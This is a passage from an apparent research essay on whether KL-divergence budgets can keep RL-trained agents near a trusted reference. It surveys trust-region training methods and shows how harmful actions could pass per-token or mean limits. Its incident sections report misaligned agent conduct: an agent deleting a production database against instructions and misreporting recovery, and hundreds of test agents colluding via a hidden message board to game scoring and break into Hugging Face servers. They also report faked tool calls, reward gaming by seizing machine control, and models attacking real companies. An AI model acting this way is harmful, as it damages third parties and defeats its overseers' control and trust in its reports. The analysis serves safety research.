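The averages may hide sharper effects in individual answers, however. One answer might depend entirely on its fourth swap and another on its thirtieth, and averaging many such answers would still produce a smooth curve. The procedure also swaps every token above the threshold, whether or not it affects the answer, so a typical answer may depend on fewer than 38 of these choices.

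Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but replacing them changed how often the model reached the right answer. A reviewer looking for suspicious wording would probably miss these tokens.

### What such changes cost in KL

At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was usually already likely under the base model. It was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Akgül and colleagues found the same pattern. Where the two models' top tokens differed, the trained model's top token had an average rank between 2.1 and 2.4 in the base model.

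Each such choice uses little of a divergence budget. A second-ranked token has a probability of at most 50%, so making it certain takes at least 0.7 nats. If its probability is 20%, that takes 1.6 nats. But making 38 of these 20% tokens certain in every answer would take 61 nats, and making 280 certain would take about 450.

These totals are far above the theoretical minimum. By the minimum-divergence formula, raising accuracy from 8.2% to 25.5% requires only 0.13 nats, and DAPO's gain requires 0.48. But the model can't identify the correct answers in advance, so training has to improve many steps of the reasoning.

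This makes it hard to choose a safe budget. If useful training takes 61 nats, a budget that allows it is also large enough to raise thirteen commands from 1% probability to certainty. A harmful choice that the reference model already ranks second or third uses as little of the budget as a useful one. An alarm for large per-token divergence might also go off dozens of times during a good answer.

At about 5% of high-divergence positions, the DAPO model's most likely token had a probability below 1% under the base model. This almost never happened with SimpleRL. In an answer with 200 high-divergence positions, 5% would be ten tokens, and making each one certain would take at least 4.6 nats of divergence. The Qwen team thinks these rare changes may contribute to DAPO's better results, but didn't test them separately.

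### When a KL penalty holds back the important tokens

A KL penalty can also prevent useful changes at the tokens that matter most. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) showed this with a small GPT-2 model that adds numbers by writing out each step. They trained it on numbers of up to a certain length, then used RL to teach it to add slightly longer ones.

The model's mistakes clustered at a few *critical tokens*, where it tended to treat a number as if it had fewer digits. If it got one of these tokens wrong, the final answer was always wrong. It was also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. Critical tokens are thus pivotal tokens that the original model is unusually uncertain about.

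With a standard KL penalty, the model started to learn the right choice at a critical token but then often returned to its original probabilities. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty where the original model was uncertain. They scored the original model's certainty from 0 to 1 and multiplied each token's penalty by this score raised to a power β. With a β of 10, a token with a certainty of 0.99 keeps 90% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.8 keeps 11%. The model then learned the critical tokens more reliably and became more accurate.

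A penalty on every token can keep the decisive ones from changing if the reward for changing them is too small relative to the penalty. The proposed remedy weakens the penalty where the reference model is uncertain. This would be risky for an agent whose reference model gives similar probabilities to deleting a file and asking first. The evidence is also limited to a model with 85 million parameters doing addition.

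### Decisive turns in agent tasks

Agents make many of their choices as whole turns, such as a message to a customer or a shell command. *PivotRL* (2026), a training method from NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, selects turns where training can make a difference. It stops a recorded task at one turn and has the model sample several actions from there. A checker accepts or rejects each action. The turn counts as a *pivot* if the results are mixed and the failures exceed a set limit.

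On two benchmarks, one for customer-service conversations and one for fixing software, 71% of randomly chosen turns gave no learning signal because every sampled action passed or every one failed. Training only on pivots, the turns where some sampled actions passed and others failed, worked better. On the customer-service benchmark, the full method scored 63.8%, compared with 59.7% without this filter and 44.4% before training.

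Some of the 71% of turns may still matter, because the filter removes turns where the model always fails, and such a turn may decide the whole task. The checker judges only whether an action is acceptable at that point and doesn't follow the task to its end. PivotRL shows that useful training signals are concentrated in a minority of turns, but it doesn't measure how much the trained agent diverges at each turn.

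The paper derives what an ideal KL-penalized update would do at a single turn. The update raises the total probability of the acceptable actions with the least possible KL divergence, as in the price formula. If the model chooses an acceptable action 10% of the time, success earns a reward of 1, and the penalty is 0.2 per nat, the ideal update raises that probability to 94% and uses about 2 nats of divergence. The calculation is the same if the checker mistakenly accepts a harmful action.

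Zhu and colleagues put agents from before and after RL in the same situations, sampled 16 actions from each and scored them. The trained agent chose better than the base model in only 47% of situations in a coding task and 43% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers deliberately inserted a mistake beforehand, these figures were 67% and 66%. The trained agent's advantage appeared late in the task, and early on it sometimes did worse than the base model.

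These are differences in quality, so they can't be compared directly with the early peak in divergence on maths problems. They suggest that an agent may improve by recovering from mistakes instead of avoiding them. Recovery is little help when the mistake is an irreversible payment or deletion.

Zhu and colleagues' likelihood measurements also suggest that useful changes in agents involve many tokens. On successful command-line tasks, the log-ratio built up to about 228 as the tasks continued, which three tokens could hardly account for. Reaching that total would take 17 changed tokens if the base model gave each a one-in-a-million chance, and about 100 if it gave each a 10% chance. The changes could still be concentrated within a trajectory of thousands of tokens, but the measurements are averaged over trajectories, so they don't show where any sudden jumps occur.

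Some evidence suggests that large changes occur at tool calls themselves. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) gives an example from an agent in a text-based household simulator. After RL, the model's preference for the marker that opens a tool call fell by 5.4 on the paper's scale, and its preference for the command "inventory" rose by 6.0. Its preference for the word "cabinet" in a later command changed by only 1.5. This is one excerpt chosen to illustrate the method, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

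Other important choices come earlier, in the reasoning. *APPO* (2026), another training method for agents, looks for places where different continuations lead to different lines of reasoning, without assuming that these places are tool calls. It doesn't rely on uncertainty alone to find them, because a model may be unsure only about which of two synonyms to use.

### Training aimed at a particular fault

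RL doesn't always concentrate its changes where a designer might expect. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract its own false claims. The trained model's average per-token KL from the original model was only 10% to 20% higher on claims that a separate checker judged unsupported than on those it judged supported, with large variation between training runs.

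The training setup may explain the small difference, because it rewarded the model for correcting a claim in a separate prompt, not for writing a true claim initially. When the trained model wrote answers without these corrections, it made only about 10% fewer false claims than before training. An average over all unsupported claims could also hide large changes at a few tokens.

Researchers haven't compared an agent that has learned to do harm with the model it came from, which is the comparison that matters most for a divergence budget. RL increases whatever earns reward, so a harmful shortcut might well spread through an agent's behaviour in the same way as a useful one. The silent teacher is one such case, with most of its divergence in the first few replies. But the number of tokens involved probably depends on the task. Better maths took dozens of token choices because the model had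 to get a whole argument right, whereas deleting the wrong backup may take only one. If an agent learned harmful behaviour by copying examples, the changes could instead be spread across its writing, as they were after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

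## Training methods: limits per token, per trajectory and on the running total

Recent RL methods limit divergence in several ways, but usually from a recent version of the model and not from a trusted reference. This version, the *rollout policy*, generates the batch of trajectories that the model is then trained on. If the model moves far from the rollout policy, the batch no longer reflects what the model would do, and training can collapse. The limits are meant to prevent this collapse, not to guarantee safety. They still show how capping the largest token divergence, the mean or the running total works on real models.

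### Limits that move with the model

Some recipes have no penalty towards a fixed reference. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on maths and tool use without a reference model. Its comparison run on a 30-billion-parameter model also had the penalty switched off. That run used GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. DAPO, which produced one of the models that the Qwen team measured, has no such penalty either. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL penalty when training teams of agents, but measures it from each agent's policy just before the update. A recipe with a KL penalty may therefore still let the model drift away from any validated policy, though these examples are too few to show how common a fixed reference is.

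A limit measured from the latest rollout policy doesn't bound the total distance from the original model. Suppose each update may move the distribution at any token by at most 0.05 nats from the rollout policy, and the updated model then generates the next batch. Within this limit, a command's probability can rise from 1% to 7.8% in one update, 19% after two, 33% after three and over 99% after nine.

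These figures average the divergence over the rollout policy's choices, as the methods below do, because the training data come from that policy. This reverses the direction used so far, which makes a big difference for rare actions. Raising a one-in-a-million command to 50% takes 6.2 nats when averaged over the agent's choices, but only 0.69 nats when averaged over the rollout policy's choices, about the same as for a one-in-a-thousand command. The reversed divergence mostly penalizes the agent for abandoning what the rollout policy did, and hardly penalizes it for doing something that policy almost never did. To reuse one of these tests as a safety limit, a developer would need to reverse the divergence again and hold the reference policy fixed.

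### Clipping the ratio at each token

The standard method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For every token in the batch, it computes the ratio of the model's current probability to the rollout policy's. Training pushes up the probabilities of tokens in trajectories that did better than expected and pushes down those in trajectories that did worse. PPO stops pushing a token's probability up once its ratio exceeds an upper limit, such as 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio falls below a lower limit, such as 0.8. A command with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2% before clipping applies. If every update used the full range, the command would become certain after 26 updates.

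Clipping removes a token's contribution to the update, but the token's probability can still move outside the clipping range because updates for other tokens change the same network.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update, even though the probability has moved only a tenth of a percentage point and the KL divergence is about 0.004 nats. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which PPO allows, even though the probability has moved 19 percentage points and the KL divergence is 0.43 nats, over 100 times as large.

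Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) instead measures how far the next-token distribution has moved from the rollout policy's. It blocks an update to a token if this shift already exceeds a threshold and the update would move the token's probability further from its rollout value. Comparing full vocabularies takes too much memory, so DPPO estimates the shift either from two groups, the written token and all others combined, or from the 20 most likely tokens plus the written one. The two versions performed about equally well.

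The objection is valid for learning. When Qi and colleagues switched off PPO's clipping for tokens with a probability below 10%, a small model learned substantially faster. PPO had mostly been clipping unlikely tokens, often where the model was uncertain, which is where trying something new is most useful.

The likelihood ratio may be the better measure for preventing rare disasters. If a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 begins a command to wipe a disk, the wipe becomes 100 times as likely. DPPO usually uses total variation distance, and a threshold of 0.15 would let a one-in-a-million command rise to 15% in one update. PPO's clipping resembles a cap on each token's likelihood ratio, but it applies only to a single update.

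Training can also fail because of very few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable training method should get it to solve nearly all of them. Without any limit on divergence, training collapsed. They then blocked only updates that had cut the probability of a token the model had written by at least 0.5 in a trajectory that did badly. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, prevented the collapse, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose.

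### Testing the largest divergence

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, computes the KL between the rollout policy and the current model at every token. If the largest value exceeds a threshold, the method drops the whole trajectory from the update. Dropping only the token that exceeded the threshold wouldn't be enough, because the rollout policy generated the later tokens with that token in context.

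The case for testing the maximum starts from a known weakness of RL on long texts. Training estimates how much an update will improve the reward by treating each token's change separately, on contexts from the old policy. It ignores the fact that a change in an early token alters every later context. If no token's KL exceeds δ, the classical bound on the resulting error is

$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; T(T-1)\,\delta$$

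for a trajectory of T tokens and a reward between 0 and 1. With 4,096 tokens and a δ of 0.0001 nats, the bound is 1,677, which is useless when the reward can't exceed 1.

The update isn't guaranteed to improve the reward, but this number isn't a bound on harm. The same limits imply a total KL of at most 0.41 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can change by more than 45 percentage points.

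Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that also use the divergence of the whole trajectory. If the total KL is 0.01 nats, the bound falls from 1,677 to 8.2, and measuring total variation directly lowers it to 4.1. That is still four times the largest possible reward, though they call the result non-vacuous. The theory explains why the maximum matters, but it doesn't justify the threshold of 0.05 nats in their experiments, which is 500 times the δ in this calculation.

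All their bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which no function of the total KL can bound (their Proposition 3.10). The proof uses a context that the rollout policy reaches with probability p. The KL is 1 nat in that context and zero everywhere else, so the maximum is 1 nat however rare the context is, while the total is p, which can be arbitrarily small.

The total in this proof is an average over trajectories. A developer could instead sum the per-token KLs along each trajectory and limit every sum separately. No single token's KL could then exceed the limit, because KLs are never negative. So the proposition applies to the usual divergence budget, but not to a stricter one that every trajectory must satisfy. The difference matters most when something outside the agent selects the rare context, such as a particular customer's name in the prompt.

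Li and colleagues note that the guarantee for Trust Region Masking requires the limit to hold in every context the rollout policy could reach, including those missing from the batch. The test rejects nothing when this condition is met, so any rejection means the guarantee doesn't apply. They therefore treat the share of accepted trajectories as a diagnostic and recommend keeping it above 70%.

A maximum is also sensitive to noise. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, a small numerical difference can change which subnetworks the token uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which such a change lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. That is a divergence of 5.9 nats, over 100 times the threshold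 in their experiments, even though training hasn't changed the model.

A longer trajectory is more likely to contain a token that exceeds the threshold by accident. If this happens to one token in 10,000, about 67% of 4,000-token trajectories pass the test, but only 37% of 10,000-token ones do. The model then learns mostly from its shorter attempts.

### Testing the average

FlashREINFORCE, a method from Hu and colleagues, trains agents on tasks that take unpredictable amounts of time. Each trajectory enters training as soon as it finishes, by which time the model may be four to eight updates ahead of the version that generated it. Before learning from a trajectory, the method averages the divergence over its tokens and discards the trajectory if the average exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues chose the mean so that the test would treat short and long trajectories alike. They recommend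 a default threshold of 0.05 nats but used values between 0.001 and 0.01 in their experiments.

To save computation, the test compares only the probability of the token actually written with that of everything else combined, so it can miss large changes. Suppose the rollout policy compresses logs with probability 50%, asks the user with probability 49% and deletes the logs with probability 1%. The current model has the last two probabilities swapped, so it deletes the logs with probability 49%. The true divergence is 1.9 nats, but if the recorded action is "compress", the measured divergence is zero. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a trajectory can pass the test however large its true divergence is.

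They compared this test with one that applied the same threshold, 0.001 nats, to individual tokens and dropped only those above it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, the trajectory test kept training stable for 2,160 updates. With the token test, accuracy on a maths competition reached 51.9% but fell to 26.3% by update 1,237, while the training reward dropped almost to zero. Dropping individual tokens left the rest of a badly drifted trajectory in the update, as Li and colleagues had argued it would.

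The evidence that the trajectory test itself helps is more mixed. In a long run on another 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy reached 33.7% with the test and 30.6% without it, and the run with the test was ahead at all seven evaluations after update 5,000. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the run without the test scored 64.0% after 1,000 updates. Two runs with it scored 66.5% and 64.7%, though the 64.7% run also used another stabilizing technique. With a threshold of 0.003, the test rejected only 0.13% of trajectories in a maths run, so it mainly protects against outliers.

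The long run also shows how quickly divergence builds up. Near the end, with the test in place, the model's measured drift from the rollout policy, a version of itself from about four updates earlier, averaged about 0.0009 nats per token. Over an 8,000-token answer, this adds up to about 7 nats. The true figure can only be higher, because the measurement ignores changes among the tokens the model did not write, though part of the measured drift may be noise from the two sets of software.

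### Limiting the running total

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit should depend on a token's position and on what came before it. A change at token t alters the context of all T − t tokens after it, so early changes can add more to the error in the training estimate. Once a trajectory has drifted, further changes start from a context the rollout policy would rarely have produced.

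Their method, CPPO, therefore combines a limit on each token with a limit on the running average. Let D_t be the total variation distance at token t, and w_t a weight that falls from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. An update that pushes the token further from the rollout policy counts only if

$$w_t D_t \;\le\; \min\{\delta,\;\; \delta + \delta_b W_{t-1} - S_{t-1}\}$$

Here S is the weighted sum of the distances so far, and W is the sum of the weights so far. For one model, δ was 0.15 and δ_b was 0.015. The first token may move by 15 percentage points. If it does, the second may move by only about 1.5, because the first has used up the initial allowance. Each further token adds about 1.5 points to the allowance. No token may use more than 15 points, except towards the end, where lower weights allow slightly more.

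A running limit prevents a trajectory from drifting early, but unused allowance carries over, so a long routine opening leaves room for a large deviation later. If the model matches the rollout policy exactly for 1,000 tokens, it can then move by the full 15 points on about 112 tokens in a row. This resembles the agent in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which copied its reference until an unprecedented event and then used its whole budget.

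The looser limit at the end would also be a poor fit for an agent. A late token does little damage to the training estimate because few tokens follow it, but the last command in a task can still delete a database.

As with Trust Region Masking, the theory helps in choosing the kind of limit but not in deciding how strict to make it. CPPO's bound on the training error is one-eighth of the bound for a uniform limit of 0.15. But at 8,000 tokens it is still about 360,000, while the reward is at most 1.

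Mao and colleagues tested each part of CPPO separately on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The position weights and the running limit each improved on DPPO, and using both worked best. Accuracy fell when they randomly shuffled the position weights within each answer, which suggests that the order of the weights matters. A version that measured KL instead of total variation did about as well.

For models that had only been pretrained, Mao and colleagues set δ_b separately for each trajectory, based on its larger divergences and within a twofold range, so that the limit wouldn't block too much early exploration. This is sensible for learning, but a safety limit that loosens when the agent diverges more would defeat its purpose.

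None of these tests limits a plain sum of KL. The closest is the test Xie and colleagues use for teams of agents, which sums the KL over all the tokens in a message but then averages over the messages in a batch. A message that diverges by 4.6 nats therefore adds only 0.0046 nats to the average over 1,000 messages. After every update, the test also starts measuring divergence from the new policy.

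### One costly choice in 10,000 tokens

The differences are easiest to see if all the limits apply to the same agent, with a fixed reference in place of the rollout policy. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 tokens and matches the reference at all but one, where it always makes a choice that the reference makes 1% of the time. This uses 4.6 nats. (Averaged over the reference's choices, the divergence would be infinite, but raising the choice to 99% instead takes 4.5 nats in either direction.)

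The mean divergence is 0.00046 nats per token, less than a hundredth of a 0.05 limit on the mean. Over 10,000 tokens, that limit would allow 500 nats, enough for 108 choices of 4.6 nats each. Even the strictest threshold that Hu and colleagues used, 0.001, allows 10 nats, enough for two. The agent would fail a limit of 0.05 nats on the largest token divergence, because 4.6 nats is 92 times that limit.

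The table adds two other agents. One has fifty chances, spread through the task, to take an action that normally has a 1% probability, and it raises that probability to 5.5% each time. The other does nothing harmful but drifts by 0.001 nats at every token, for instance by choosing one of two equally good wordings 52% of the time instead of 50%.

| Limit | One 1% choice raised to 99% (4.5 nats) | Fifty 1% chances raised to 5.5% (2.5 nats) | Slight drift at every token (10 nats) |
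|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio at each token between 0.8 and 1.2, as in PPO | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed |
| Total variation of 0.15 at each token, as in DPPO | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Largest token KL of 0.05 nats | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Mean KL of 0.05 nats | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Largest KL of 0.1 and mean of 0.002 nats | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| KL of 0.1 nats per token and running mean of 0.002, as in CPPO's KL version | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
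| Total KL of 1 nat | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

With a fixed reference, the ratio limit gives the results a safety team would want in all three cases, but it would also reject nearly all the changes that make training useful. A token whose probability rises from 20% to 90% has a ratio of 4.5, whether it corrects an algebra mistake or deletes a file.

The limit on the total is the only KL limit in the table that rejects the agent with fifty chances, but it also rejects the harmless agent. It treats 10 nats of divergence in phrasing the same as 10 nats of divergence in decisions.

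### Many small changes under a per-token limit

The agent with fifty chances shows that a limit on single tokens can fail without a limit on the total. At 0.05 nats per token, an action that the reference takes with 1% probability can rise to about 5.5% at each chance. The reference takes the action at least once in 39% of tasks, while the agent does so in 94% if the chances are independent. If the divergence is instead averaged over the reference's choices, as in Trust Region Masking, the same limit allows 7.8% at each chance and 98% over the task.

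Adding a limit on the mean doesn't help. If the task continues after the action, the fifty changes total 2.5 nats, which averages 0.00025 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. That is a quarter of the strictest mean limit above.

The effect is larger for a rarer action. If the reference takes the action once in 10,000 chances, it does so in about 0.5% of tasks with fifty chances. The same limit of 0.05 nats lets the agent raise the probability to 1.3% at each chance, and so to 48% over the task. That rise requires at least 1.8 nats however the agent achieves it, so a total budget of 1 nat would rule it out, but could still allow a rise to about 30%. Keeping the action below 7% of tasks would require a budget of about 0.1 nats.

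A chance could also be a point where the agent can write a justification for the command, like the false approval in the full-disk example. An agent that plans its work at fifty points has fifty chances to write one, and a per-token limit allows it to be slightly more likely to do so each time.

### What stricter limits cost

A limit on the largest divergence at any step stops an agent from making a rare choice certain in one step, even in contexts so rare that they hardly affect the average. The agent could still reach the same outcome through many small changes, which a limit on the total prevents. A limit on the mean adds little protection on long tasks unless the developer lowers it in proportion to task length, which makes it a limit on the total.

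Combining limits can allow each one to be looser. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and found that limiting either the maximum divergence to 0.05 nats or the mean to 0.001 was enough to keep training stable. Training failed when they doubled either limit and used it alone, but succeeded when they used both doubled limits together. The limit on the maximum caught outliers, while the limit on the mean kept general drift down.

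Mao and colleagues compared most of these methods on four models. The table shows the best accuracy each reached on three years of AIME, an American maths competition, within the same number of training steps.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with PPO's clipping | 27.9% | 8.9% | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| DPPO | 28.2% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 49.2% |
| Trust Region Masking, maximum | 25.2% | 9.7% | 26.7% | 20.3% |
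| Trust Region Masking, mean | 26.9% | 11.7% | 28.0% | 49.0% |
| CPPO | 31.9% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 54.8% |

The test on the maximum did worse than the test on the mean for every model, and on the largest model it lost more than half the accuracy. That model was a mixture of experts and wrote answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Both traits make isolated spikes in divergence more likely, so the test may have discarded much of the useful data. Mao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, with settings from the original papers, and a better threshold might have narrowed the gap. Still, the method that guards best against a single decisive choice lost the most accuracy in this comparison.

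A strict limit on the total can do even more harm. In some early runs, Hu and colleagues required the geometric mean of a trajectory's token ratios to stay between 0.999 and 1.001. For a 10,000-token trajectory, this limits the log-likelihood ratio to about 10 nats in either direction. The test rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

All these drawbacks arise when the model has to stay close to a version of itself from a few updates earlier. They would probably be much greater with a fixed reference, because the changes from every update would count against the same limit. Making the base model's second choice certain, a typical change in the maths measurements, takes at least 0.7 nats. A maximum of 0.05 would block almost all such changes, and a total of 1 nat would allow only one.

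A developer could choose looser limits, such as 2 nats at any token and 60 nats in total. These limits would allow about as many changes as the less heavily trained of the Qwen team's two models needed on AIME problems, but they would also let an agent raise a command's probability from 1% to 58% at thirty points in the same task.

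## Incident reports: how much of the harm rested on a few actions

In July 2025, a coding agent sold by Replit deleted a customer's production database. The customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, described the incident publicly as it unfolded. He had been building an app with the agent for more than a week and had told it not to change anything without his permission. The agent ran a command that erased the app's records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him, incorrectly, that the data couldn't be restored.

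By this account, one command caused the harm in more than a week of otherwise ordinary coding, which is consistent with a long routine task having very few decisive actions.

However, the agent may not have diverged from the reference at all. Replit had already released it to customers, so a developer would naturally choose that version as the reference, and an agent's divergence from itself is zero even when it deletes a database. If a released agent wipes a database once in 100,000 tasks, it will wipe about ten in a million tasks without using any of the divergence budget.

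The command may also have come after the real mistake. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the agent went wrong when it treated an empty result as a fault it had to fix.

### An attack by 700 agents

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, took many commands. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a secret string from a target program. Some of the tasks seem to be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

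OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board between July 8 and July 13, and found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these agents were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could pass it without solving the task.

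The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes "thousands of small, automated decisions" and reconstructs about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The busiest day, July 11, had only 44% of the actions, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

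The transcripts were also much longer than the 10,000 tokens assumed so far. Wijk and colleagues put many of them at several million tokens, including tool output. If an agent wrote one million tokens itself, a limit on mean divergence of 0.001 nats per token would allow 1,000 nats in total.

### Were any of the actions decisive?

Some of the 17,600 actions clearly mattered more than others. On July 10, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data. That afternoon, another agent ran the first command on Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack when the server returned the private data, and the share soon rose above 90%.

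Probably none of these three actions changed the chance of the outcome by much on its own. OpenAI reports that two agents independently took control of the machines hosting their test environments on July 9, and that agents found a second way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Earlier that month, OpenAI had closed a route that agents had used to take over an internal server. When the tests resumed, agents reached the internet by another route within about a day. Hundreds of agents were looking for openings, so missing one discovery might only have delayed the attack.

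The incident also developed over weeks. Agents left their first message for each other on May 12 and first reached outside systems through the internal server on May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Stopping the tests then might have changed the outcome more than changing any one of the agents' later actions, and a divergence budget doesn't cover decisions by staff.

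A total budget could exclude a sustained attack more easily than a single deletion. If one agent had to make a hundred separate choices, each of which the reference makes 10% of the time, it would need 230 nats. A budget of 10 nats would rule this out, though a mean limit might not. But the Hugging Face agents divided the work, so each needed to make only some of the unlikely choices.

### One budget per agent, or one for all of them

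Suppose the reference would find and use a way into another company's servers in one task out of a million. A single agent that does so half the time diverges by at least 6.2 nats. If 1,200 agents work independently, each needs only a 0.058% chance of success to give even odds that at least one succeeds, which takes just 0.003 nats per agent. A budget of 1 nat per agent would therefore be far too loose to prevent a break-in by the group.

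The developer could instead treat all 1,200 agents as one policy with one budget. The reference's chance of at least one break-in is about 0.12%, and a budget of 1 nat for the whole group allows that chance to rise to about 23%. But the harmless drift of all 1,200 agents would also count towards that 1 nat, leaving each agent less than 0.001 nats for an entire task.

After one agent succeeds, the others read its message. The chain rule for KL divergence assumes that the agent and the reference face the same environment, which now includes a message board full of stolen credentials. A later agent's per-token divergence is therefore measured against what the reference would do after reading the same board. If the reference would also join in, joining uses almost none of the budget.

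Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." After such a sentence, the commands may add little divergence, as with the false approval in the full-disk example.

Long tasks gave the agents more chances to reach this point. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more reasoning tokens or harder tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

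### Six runs out of 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases and announced on July 30, 2026 that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden string. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. The test environments were misconfigured and did have internet access.

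Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as finding incidents in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, with four of the six affecting the same organisation. In those four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the model, Opus 4.7, had trouble reaching the practice target, attacked the real company instead, extracted credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data.

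In another incident, a Claude model broke into a company's application using basic techniques. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the model then worked out that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

These cases fall between Replit and Hugging Face in the number of actions involved. Extracting credentials and reaching a database takes several steps, but no large group of agents worked for days to do it. The published counts are of runs, not commands, so it's hard to say how many commands each break-in took.

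The most important choice may have been whether to continue once the target looked real. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that the three models behaved differently at that point. If a reference model stops half the time and an agent never stops, the agent's divergence from the reference on this choice is only 0.7 nats.

An average over all the runs would hide almost any divergence in the six.

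### Harm with little or no divergence

An agent can attack a simulated company and a real one with the same commands. In the Anthropic tests, attacking the target was the task, and a reference that had passed every check in simulation would presumably have attacked it too. An agent identical to that reference has zero divergence in both environments, but it does harm only in the real one. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the divergence, so the divergence doesn't measure mistakes in setting up the environment.

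The Hugging Face case raises a different problem, because it involved a model that OpenAI already trusted enough to release. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The other 5% ran on the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it had fewer safeguards in the tests than it has for customers. One of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset.

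By a rough estimate, joining the attack took little divergence. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from 122 GPT-5.6 Sol agents that had used the message board, and about 35 of them (5% of 700) joined. That is around 29%, compared with about 62% of the research model's 1,074 agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference, raising the rate from 29% to 62% requires at least 0.23 nats, and raising it to 100% requires 1.2. The two groups may have had different tasks and amounts of time, and the research model surely diverged from GPT-5.6 Sol in many other ways. Still, a budget of 1 nat wouldn't by itself have ruled out the difference in how often they joined.

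Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp through an interface that couldn't set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such out-of-scope probing became more common over one of the training runs that led to the research model. A limit measured from a recent rollout policy wouldn't prevent this increase, because after enough updates the rollout policy does the probing too.

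With a better-chosen reference, the attack would have required more divergence. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Suppose a model does this in 50% of tasks without this setup and in 0.5% with it. An agent that does it in 50% of tasks must then diverge by at least 2.0 nats from the model with the setup, but may not diverge at all from the model without it. A developer who picks a reference therefore has to specify its prompt and tools as well as its weights.

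### What nobody has measured

None of these accounts appears to report the agents' token probabilities alongside those of a reference policy. Without them, we can't tell whether any of the agents stayed within a given budget, or whether a budget would have stopped them. The estimate from joining rates is only a lower bound on the KL for one event, and the true trajectory KL could be hundreds of times larger.

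The records have other weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so the log showed a command or result that differed from what had happened. All the fakes they found were small tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. They also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they warn that these agents made mistakes.

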